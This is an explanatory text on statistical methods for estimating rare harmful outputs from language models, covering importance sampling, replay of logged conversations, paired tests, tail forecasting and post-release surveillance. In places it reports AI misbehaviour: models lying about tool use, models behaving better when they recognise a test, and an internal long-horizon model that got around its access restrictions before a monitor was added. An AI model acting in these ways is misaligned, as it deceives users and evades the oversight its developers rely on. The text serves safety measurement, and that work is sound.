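The most direct check is to sample from the target itself. By the rule of three, 60,000 replies sampled this way have a 95% chance of including at least one refusal followed by compliance. The testers can then calculate the weight that this reply would have had under the proposal. A weight of 5, when the others are 0.0001, would show that the proposal undersamples such replies. The number of harmful replies is weaker evidence. The testers would expect three in 60,000 from their estimate and find six on average, but they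 would find six or more 8% of the time even if the estimate were right. This check cancels much of the saving from importance sampling, so it may be practical for only a few prompts.

They can also keep every weight at or below 2 by drawing half of the sample from the target and half from the proposal, with the weight p(x) / (½p(x) + ½q(x)). In the example, reaching a 10% error would then take about 830,000 replies, slightly fewer than plain sampling. But 97% of samples of 1,000 replies would still contain no refusals followed by compliance.

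### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under fairly general conditions importance sampling needs roughly e^D samples, failing with far fewer and succeeding with far more. Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal q* and the proposal in use, q. It equals the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over harmful replies, weighted by how often the target gives each one.

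| Proposal, for a true rate of 1 in 10,000 | Share of replies that are harmful | e^D | Replies for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself (plain sampling) | 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Equal weights | 50% | 2 | 100 |
| Overlooks half the harm | 50% | 220 | 2.5 million |
| Half target, half the proposal above | 25% | 180 | 830,000 |

The simple rule fails in the third row, where it suggests that a few hundred replies should be enough, yet even 1,000 almost always give the wrong answer. The rule works when the logarithm is similar for most harmful replies, but here it is 0 for half of them and 10.8 for the other half. The full theorem includes a term for this spread and gives no guarantee for a sample of 1,000.

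*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as events become rarer, the estimate converges on the true rate if and only if the sample size n is much larger than q*(x)/q(x) for almost all of the target's harmful replies. In the example, the ratio is 50,000 for half of those replies, so n must be many times larger than 50,000. For plain sampling, the ratio is always 1/p, which is 10,000 here, so n must be many times larger than 10,000.

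Testers cannot check either condition from the proposal's replies alone, because both depend on harmful replies that the proposal may never produce. The theory is more useful for choosing between proposals. Testers can also compare proposals using the chi-squared divergence, which *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates to both the required sample size and the effective sample size.

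Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging convergence by the variance of the observed weights. Their work was prompted by a puzzle from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had used importance sampling to estimate how many paths cross a 10-by-10 grid without meeting themselves. His estimate of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ fluctuated hugely during sampling, yet an exact count later showed that it was surprisingly accurate. Either a small or a large observed spread can therefore mislead testers.

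### Harmful replies from five open models

The fullest application to safety is *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without adding any tricks to get around refusals. Each model answered each request once by always picking its most likely next token, and 10,000 times by picking tokens at random, as chatbots normally do. A small judge model scored the replies for harm.

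| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column probably overstates the danger somewhat. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful reply to 63% of requests. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest the judge's error rate on their refusals was lower than that, but a few of the rarest cases could easily be mistakes.

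Angell and colleagues then tried to estimate each request's rate of harmful replies from far fewer samples. For each target model, they prepared a set of versions altered to different degrees. They generated the opening of each reply from a blend of the altered version's and the target's token probabilities, and the rest from the target alone, so only the opening affects the weight. Stronger alterations produced more harmful replies but also more uneven weights. They used a tenth of the requests to select the version that seemed closest to the ideal proposal, then used that version for every request. For all five target models, the selected version had a smaller error than the alternatives.

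With 500 to 1,000 replies per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain replies, which is 10 to 20 times as many. Angell and colleagues report that 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. But at that rate, 10,000 plain replies contain only one harmful reply on average, which gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Agreement with such an imprecise estimate is a weak test. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harm. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, this excludes more than a third of requests and makes the average plain-sampling estimate for the rest about 60% too high. The evidence for the method is much stronger at rates of 1 in 1,000 and above.

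The method also worked on harmless questions that invite a bad answer, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. On 20 questions that could elicit made-up facts and 20 that could elicit flattery, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size in both models tested. The advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

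The most important finding for safety testing may be that paraphrasing a request often changes the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of the 313 requests, though it refused for four of them. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase.

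The worst of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so Angell and colleagues checked the result with plain sampling, drawing 100 replies to each wording of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the requests with the original wording and 61% with the worst paraphrase. The share rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people make the same request in their own words. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates in extreme-value forecasts of the worst request among many.

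### Improving the proposal in steps

Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to construct and select their proposals, and these are hard to find when the harm is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid needing such examples by training the proposal in steps. They start from the target model, sample some replies, and change the model slightly so that harmful replies become more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the target and grows stronger when the effective sample size falls too low. They repeat the sampling and updating 300 times, then estimate the rate of harmful replies from fresh samples.

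The training needs a signal that rises as the event gets closer. For an agent that might delete an important database, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability that it issues any delete command. If the signal also rewards harmless deletions, the testers waste some samples. If it misses some of the ways the harmful deletion can happen, the proposal will miss them too, and the estimate will probably be too low.

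Yang and colleagues tested the method on harmless events so that they could know the right answers. Most of their 319 events were a particular word appearing in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". A word with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear, but researchers can add up the probabilities that the model gives it at each step. For the rarest words, this gave reference rates with errors of around 1%.

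With GPT-2 Small, importance sampling needed about 1,100 replies of 50 tokens for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, for words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Plain sampling needed 92 million. Training the proposal distribution took another 38,400 replies, but counting all computation, importance sampling was still more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling on average. An earlier method, which repeatedly rewrites parts of existing replies, found no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

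Training the proposal wastes computing when the event is common. For three words in a set order with a probability of 1 in 390, the method needed a twelfth as many replies as plain sampling but about 60 times as much computing. It also saved less when several words could appear in any order, because the proposal had to cover more ways the event could happen. These results are good evidence that the mathematics works for extremely rare events in small models. It is unknown whether the method can estimate the probability of harmful advice, because advice can be harmful in many more ways than a word can appear.

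### Splitting promising replies

Testers can also do without a proposal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) borrows a 1990s method for simulating how proteins bind. The target model writes every word, but testers pause it at intervals, copy the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards harm, and discard some of the others.

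Suppose the testers start 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 1/1,000. After a few words, 10 look risky. These have a combined weight of 0.01, so the testers can replace them with 500 copies that weigh 0.00002 each. They thin the other 990 to 500 replies that weigh 0.00198 each, which keeps the total weight at 1. The target then finishes all 1,000 replies. If five of the risky copies end in harm and nothing else does, the estimated rate of harm is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

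The estimate is correct on average however the testers group the replies, but poor grouping, like a bad proposal, makes it vary widely from test to test. If half the harm came from replies that looked safe at the pause, then in about 97% of tests none of the 500 safe-looking replies would end in harm, so the testers would usually report half the true rate.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories and occasionally produces toxic ones. For one prompt, about 1 in 80,000 stories was toxic. When they grouped unfinished stories by a toxicity score alone, the method was less efficient than plain sampling, because a story's early words are a poor predictor of how it ends. Grouping by the model's internal activity first and by the score later made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

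They also report smaller errors than with two proposal-based methods, one of them from Angell and colleagues, but this comparison is weak. The reference rate for the story prompt is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its 95% interval easily includes the average estimates from all three methods. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26, which is not rare. For the disinformation request, 2.3% of the proposal's replies were harmful, compared with 2.6% of the target's. A proposal that produces less harm than the target is clearly not working as intended, so its errors are little evidence of how a well-chosen proposal would perform.

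The weighted-ensemble method has its clearest advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event six to seven times as common, and reused the same stories. The proposal-based estimates were around 60% too low because the proposals concentrated on the original event. The weighted-ensemble estimates that used internal activity stayed within about 2% of the reference. This would help a company whose clinicians often revise what counts as a harmful response.

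### Choosing which errors to avoid

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) return to the original problem of rare inputs and use multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the samples closest to the event, copies them and varies the copies slightly. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions of samples that pass each step.

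Their tests estimated how often a particular token would be a model's most likely next token, given random input. They sampled the model's internal activity, which is easier to vary slightly than text. They had to assume a mathematical distribution for this activity, and some of their underestimates came from a poor fit. Their models had only one to four layers, so the results may not carry over to a modern chatbot.

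Parulekar and Liu also propose a way to score such estimates. Some existing scores treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong, and searches for rare inputs often return exactly zero. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling over inputs beat extrapolating from the model's internal activity. But according to Parulekar and Liu, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which testers of a real model would not have.

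The new score stays finite at zero and has a setting, α, that controls how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times as large as for the high one. Multilevel splitting generally did best when the score penalized both errors about equally, while extrapolation did best when it penalized underestimates more, because extrapolation tended to overestimate.

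A bias towards overestimates may suit a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but it is less suitable for testing a safeguard. Extrapolation overestimated the rarest events most, and a safeguard that works makes harm rarer, so the bias could make the safeguard look less effective than it is. For example, if a safeguard halved the true rate of harm, but the estimate was 2 times the true rate without the safeguard and 2.5 times the true rate with it, the estimated reduction would be only 37.5%.

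### Comparing a model with and without a safeguard

Let p₀ be the rate without the safeguard and p₁ the rate with it, so that the relative reduction is 1 − p₁/p₀. If the two estimates are independent and have relative standard errors e₀ and e₁, the relative standard error of the ratio is about

√(e₀² + e₁²)

If each estimate has an error of 10%, their ratio has an error of 14%. For a safeguard that halves the rate, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 34% to 62%. Detecting a halving with 80% power requires an error of at most about 17.5% in each estimate.

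Estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate, the standard in some of the tests by Yang and colleagues, are far too imprecise for comparing two rates. If 95% of the estimates of each rate are that close, the ratio between them can easily be wrong by a factor of 26, so a halving could look like a 98% reduction or a 13-fold increase. Such estimates can still show whether a harm occurs once in a thousand replies or once in a billion.

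Coverage failures are worse because the error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, until the sample is large enough to include the overlooked replies. Suppose a company retrains its model as a safeguard, but the rate of harmful replies stays at 1 in 10,000. Before retraining, none of the harmful replies began with a refusal, but now half of them do. If the proposal for the retrained model almost never generates replies that begin with a refusal, testers will estimate a rate of 1 in 20,000, with a narrow interval, and the retraining will appear to have halved the harm. The errors would cancel if both proposals overlooked the same share of harm, but testers cannot assume this, so they should run the plain-sampling check on both versions.

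Testers can reduce the random error in the ratio of the two estimates by using one set of replies for both. If the safeguard is retraining, they weight each reply once with the old model's probabilities and once with the new model's. The two estimates then tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their errors partly cancel in the ratio. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error in the ratio falls from 14% to about 6%. But the proposal distribution must cover the harmful replies of both versions.

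A filter on the model's replies is even easier to test, because it doesn't change how likely the model is to write them. Testers can run the filter on the harmful replies they sampled and calculate the weighted share it blocks. For example, 100 replies from a proposal with a 50% event rate would contain about 50 harmful ones. If those had equal weights and the filter blocked 25 of them, the estimated reduction would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 64%. A randomised trial would need far more conversations, but it would measure the effect across the whole service instead of for one prompt.

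### From prompts to users

To calculate importance weights, testers need the exact probability that the target model assigns to each token, and to build a proposal they usually need the model itself. A company has this access to its own models, but outside evaluators rarely do unless the model is open.

These estimates of harm also all depend on a judge, and importance sampling can magnify a single mistake by the judge. If half of a proposal's replies are harmless, the average weight of those replies is about 2. Wrongly flagging one reply of that weight in a sample of 1,000 adds about 0.002 to the estimate, or about 20 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000. People should therefore reread the flagged replies with the largest weights.

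Importance sampling is even harder to use for long conversations. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that do not write out their reasoning first. They explain how to extend the method to several turns, but testers would need a simulated user that responds like a real person. Multiplying the weights across turns would also make them more uneven.

Even a perfect estimate for each prompt would not give the rate of harm among users, because that rate also depends on how often people send each prompt. If a test leaves out the few prompts that cause most of the harm, measuring the others more precisely doesn't help.

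## Predicting rates from logged conversations and small tests

Testers can use a chat service's logs to estimate, before release, how a new model will behave. In a method called replay, they take a random sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Because the sample reflects the mix of conversations in real use, the share of new replies with an event is a direct forecast of the rate after release.

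### OpenAI's forecasts

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested replay on the reasoning versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. A judge based on GPT-5 labelled the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from unsafe help with self-harm to false claims about using tools. After each release, the same judge measured the real rates.

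The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They revised them on 20 April, after the release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome, although not all of them were made before the release.

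OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in events per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× |
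| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

These are among the few published rates of harmful replies in real use. The judge flagged unsafe help with self-harm in about 1 reply in 27,000. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 50,000, false alarms would account for more than half of that rate. The sample leaves out temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. People may prefer a temporary chat for a sensitive subject, so the true rate could be higher.

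Replay predicted the jump in lying about tools almost exactly, but it forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, which actually more than doubled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Of the 11 forecasts for harmful content (the first four rows and seven others), eight were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

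Williams and colleagues looked for the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the model's real rates, so any gap comes from the simulation. They then compared these results with replays of GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of different openings. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, probably because it generated replies with software different from the live service's. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5×.

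### Was replay better than simpler forecasts?

OpenAI's usual tests use "challenging prompts", real prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the challenging prompts predicted seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed the test, so the results could not show a direction. Across all 27 changes, including smaller ones, replay predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

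Some of the "large" changes may be noise. The rate of extremist content fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. With about 200,000 conversations from each release, that would be a fall from roughly four events to two.

The assumption that every rate would stay the same was a harder baseline to beat. Replay's forecasts were closer than this baseline for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Replay was closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Selecting them afterwards also guarantees that the "no change" forecast is wrong by at least that factor.

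The registered test against challenging prompts was more favourable to replay, which initially gave the better rate estimate in 8 of 9 categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it reduced the count to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047), and they say this result should not count as confirmatory.

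### Rare harms, outsiders and agents

OpenAI's stated floor of 1 in 200,000 messages follows from the sample size. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies contains one event on average, and none 37% of the time. The floor is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect a new kind if it appeared at least ten times. Even with 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000.

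Models often recognise tests and may behave better in them. Replay reduces this problem, whatever the sample size. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests.

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private logs. Replaying WildChat correctly identified which of two models misbehaved less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

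Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and websites that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. A judge that saw a real and an imitated session side by side mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code from that time, and records of past tool responses, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of this kind, based on the company's internal coding sessions.

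### Testing a safeguard in pairs

Testers can also replay each conversation twice, once with a safeguard and once without. Most pairs will have no event in either version, and a few will have one in both. Neither kind of pair shows any difference between the versions. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the pairs that disagree. Let b be the number of pairs with an event only without the safeguard, and c the number with an event only with it. If the safeguard has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to be of either kind, so the coin-toss calculation for a two-arm trial gives the p-value here too. When b + c is large, testers can instead calculate

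(b − c)² / (b + c)

and call the result significant if it exceeds 3.84, the square of 1.96.

The same test applies to OpenAI's direction forecasts, since both methods predicted the same 13 large changes. Replay was right about five changes that the challenging prompts got wrong, and the reverse never happened. That difference is just short of significance. Over all 27 changes, the split was 6 to 2 in replay's favor, with a p-value of 29%. Replay's advantage in predicting direction is plausible, but there are too few cases to establish it.

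Pairing helps most when the safeguard is a filter that checks a finished draft and replaces it with a harmless message if it looks dangerous. Testers then need only one draft per conversation, because the draft is what the user would see without the filter. Suppose the filter blocks half of the harmful drafts on the invented chat service and never adds harm. Then c is always 0, and b grows by one for every 20,000 conversations on average. As with a perfect safeguard in a two-arm trial, 80% power requires an expected b of about 7.9, or about 158,000 conversations. A randomised trial needs 942,000 across its two arms, because the number of risky conversations in each arm also varies by chance.

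With a judge that has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the paired test needs about 176,000 conversations, and reviewers would also have fewer flagged drafts to check, about 190 instead of 1,100.

A test of this size can show that the filter works, but it measures the effect imprecisely. If the filter cannot add harm, a single blocked harmful draft proves that it prevents some, so it is more useful to estimate the size of the reduction. If 158,000 conversations contain 16 harmful drafts and the filter blocks eight, the exact 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 25% to 75%. Estimating the reduction to within ten percentage points requires about 96 harmful drafts, or about 960,000 conversations.

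### When the safeguard is a retrained model

A retrained model writes a new reply instead of filtering the old one, which brings back some of the noise that pairing removed. If an opening leads to a harmful reply only once in 100 tries, a harmful reply from the old model will nearly always be paired with a harmless one from the new model, even if retraining changed nothing. The number of pairs needed is approximately

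n = (z_α + z_β)² × (p_b + p_c) / (p_b − p_c)²

where p_b and p_c are the shares of pairs that add to b and to c. The table applies this formula to retraining that halves the harm in every risky opening. The row for the filter uses the exact test.

| Design | Conversations | Replies to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the same draft | 158,000 | 158,000 |
| Retrained model, risky openings go wrong 50% of the time before retraining | 314,000 | 628,000 |
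| Retrained model, risky openings go wrong 1% of the time before retraining | 468,000 | 936,000 |
| Two separate arms | 942,000 | 942,000 |

In the third row, pairing reduces the number of logged conversations but almost nothing else. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a chance of harm below 1%, so pairing may not help much when testing retrained models.

Testers should also replay both models with the same software, so that flaws shared by the two replays partly cancel. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed replies with the old model's logged ones would have made calculator hacking appear to fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000, when the real rate tripled.

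OpenAI used a form of replay to test safeguards for an internal model that works on its own for long periods. The model had got around restrictions on its access to outside systems, so the company paused its use and built a monitor that can interrupt a session. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it then replayed a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low in severity, but it published no counts. It also warns that a replayed session may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Such a replay cannot show whether the monitor would have caught that misbehaviour. The set contained only known incidents, so the result does not show how the safeguards handle new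 ones.

### Running a filter silently

A company can also run a filter silently on live traffic. The filter checks every reply and records whether it would have blocked that reply, but the user receives it either way. This gives the same paired data as replay, but from current traffic and without simulation. The invented service would collect 158,000 conversations in under four hours, although a full week would better represent its users. The record also shows how many harmless replies the filter would have blocked.

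Nobody is worse off than before the test, but the company would let through replies that its own filter had marked as dangerous. About 16 harmful replies would reach users in 158,000 conversations. The company can avoid this by switching the filter on and keeping the blocked drafts for review. Reviewers can still count how many harmful drafts the filter caught and missed. But the conversation may go differently after the first block, so only the drafts up to that point show what would have happened without the filter.

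### What the user would have done next

Neither replay nor a silent run shows how users react to a safeguard. The filter in the earlier example blocked 80 of every 100 harmful drafts, but 30 of the 80 blocked users rephrased the request and got a harmful answer. A paired test of drafts would measure an 80% reduction, while the number of conversations with a harmful reply fell by only 50%.

Replay cannot test a crisis banner at all, because the banner leaves the model's reply unchanged. That takes a randomised trial.

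Replay can also misjudge a retrained model, because the earlier replies in a logged conversation came from the old one. If 30 of those replies gradually deepened a user's despair, a better model might have steered the conversation elsewhere by the fifth. Replay starts the new model at the thirty-first reply, so it misses that benefit. It could also miss a harm that the new model would build up slowly. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But they were predicting how often models misbehave, so their result is weak evidence about how users respond to a refusal.

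Some of these reactions are common enough that testers can measure them with a small sample. If 30 of every 80 blocked users rephrase and succeed, testers could estimate that share to within about ten percentage points by following 100 blocked users.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

When a harm is too rare to appear in a replay, testers can estimate how likely each query is to cause it, which Jones and colleagues call the query's elicitation probability. A test of 1,000 queries may produce no harmful reply, yet show that one query has a 1% chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

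They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier query. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. This pattern is characteristic of the Gumbel distribution, so Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

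ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The corresponding probability is p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1% and the tenth riskiest 0.1%. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −15.6, which gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1% |
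| 10,000 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 26% |

Many low-risk queries can together pose a greater danger than the single riskiest query. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this aggregate risk, by combining the probabilities measured in the test with those forecast for rarer queries.

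### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each subject. The researchers mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would answer with one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

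Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore has a substantial chance of being badly wrong.

The Gumbel-tail method's predictions were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of just the riskiest, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time and off by a factor of about 250 on average.

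The method did better in a smaller test that was closer to real use. Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of the harmful information. Forecasts covering up to 10,000 queries were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In some cases, a later query had an elicitation probability above 50% although no test query did. The method predicted 75% of these cases.

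Sampling enough replies to measure each query's risk takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used importance sampling to estimate these risks, then used a random 30% of 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the risk of unseen ones. Parulekar and Liu suggest using their own rare-event estimates as inputs to such forecasts.

As with importance sampling, an error of a factor of ten is much too large to show whether a safeguard halves the harm. A forecast for the riskiest query also doesn't estimate the overall rate, so a safeguard could halve that rate without changing the forecast.

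### When the line bends

The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test includes the kinds of queries that will turn out to be riskiest. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines these assumptions separately. Forecasts tend to be too low if the tail is heavier than the line allows and too high if it is lighter. Random error usually raises forecasts, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that only 34% of forecasts were too low.

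Errors can be much larger when the test misses a kind of query. Suppose that one query in 100,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including one, but a million queries contain about ten. If the test missed the trick, the forecast in the example above would still be 26% for the riskiest of a million queries. A better formula cannot correct this if the ordinary queries contain no information about the rare ones.

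Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050 prompts. They split the prompts at random, so changing user behaviour cannot explain the low forecasts.

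Their remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allow only adjustments that would lower a risk score, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a typical factor of 3.3. The approach is promising, but the model can learn only from the kinds of rare input in its training set, so a trick that nobody has recorded could still make the forecast wrong.

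*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the loss of precision at low rates by estimating the probability of rare failures directly, without access to the model's internals. Testers specify the distribution of prompts that the estimate applies to, so they still have to show that this distribution resembles real use.

### Whether future queries resemble past ones

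Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same pool, which guarantees that the two are alike, so they did not study changes in what users send. A company can run a harder test by splitting its logs by date. For example, it could forecast February's riskiest queries from a small sample of January's and compare the forecast with what February's users sent.

OpenAI's replays give some evidence about ordinary traffic. Changes in the openings between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accounted for errors of at most about 2.5×. But rates of misbehaviour also varied while a single model was in use, and for the median category they varied more than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent logs, which should help when use changes gradually.

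Recent logs help much less if the new release changes what people can do. A model that can operate a web browser will receive requests that nobody sent to a predecessor that couldn't. Old logs also can't contain the tricks that attackers will invent to get around a new filter.

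## Watching for harm after release

Some harms appear only after a model is released. Drug regulators face a similar problem, so they monitor approved drugs for reactions too rare to show up in trials. The first rotavirus vaccine is a useful example because it harmed roughly one infant in 10,000, close to the rate of harmful responses on the hypothetical chat service.

### The first rotavirus vaccine

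Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the 1990s it caused more than 50,000 hospital stays and 20 to 40 deaths a year in the United States, and about 600,000 deaths a year worldwide. In August 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, an oral vaccine that infants took in three doses.

The trials had already shown a possible sign of harm. Five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the bowel folds into the next, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the control groups. Even if the vaccine had no effect on the risk, at least five of the six cases would occur in vaccinated infants 39% of the time, because there were more than twice as many of them. The possible risk appeared in the package insert, and the committee that advises the government on vaccines asked for surveillance.

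Much of that surveillance relied on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the FDA. VAERS accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and families. According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, it received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between December 1998 and early June 1999. It had received four for other vaccines in the previous eight years. By 7 July there were 15 reports for RotaShield, and 12 of those infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

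CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* explained that month that the total was not alarming in itself. Before the vaccine, about 51 infants in 100,000 were hospitalized with the condition each year. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, so chance alone would produce about 15 cases in the week after a dose (1,500,000 × 7/365 × 51/100,000). VAERS had reports of only 11 such cases.

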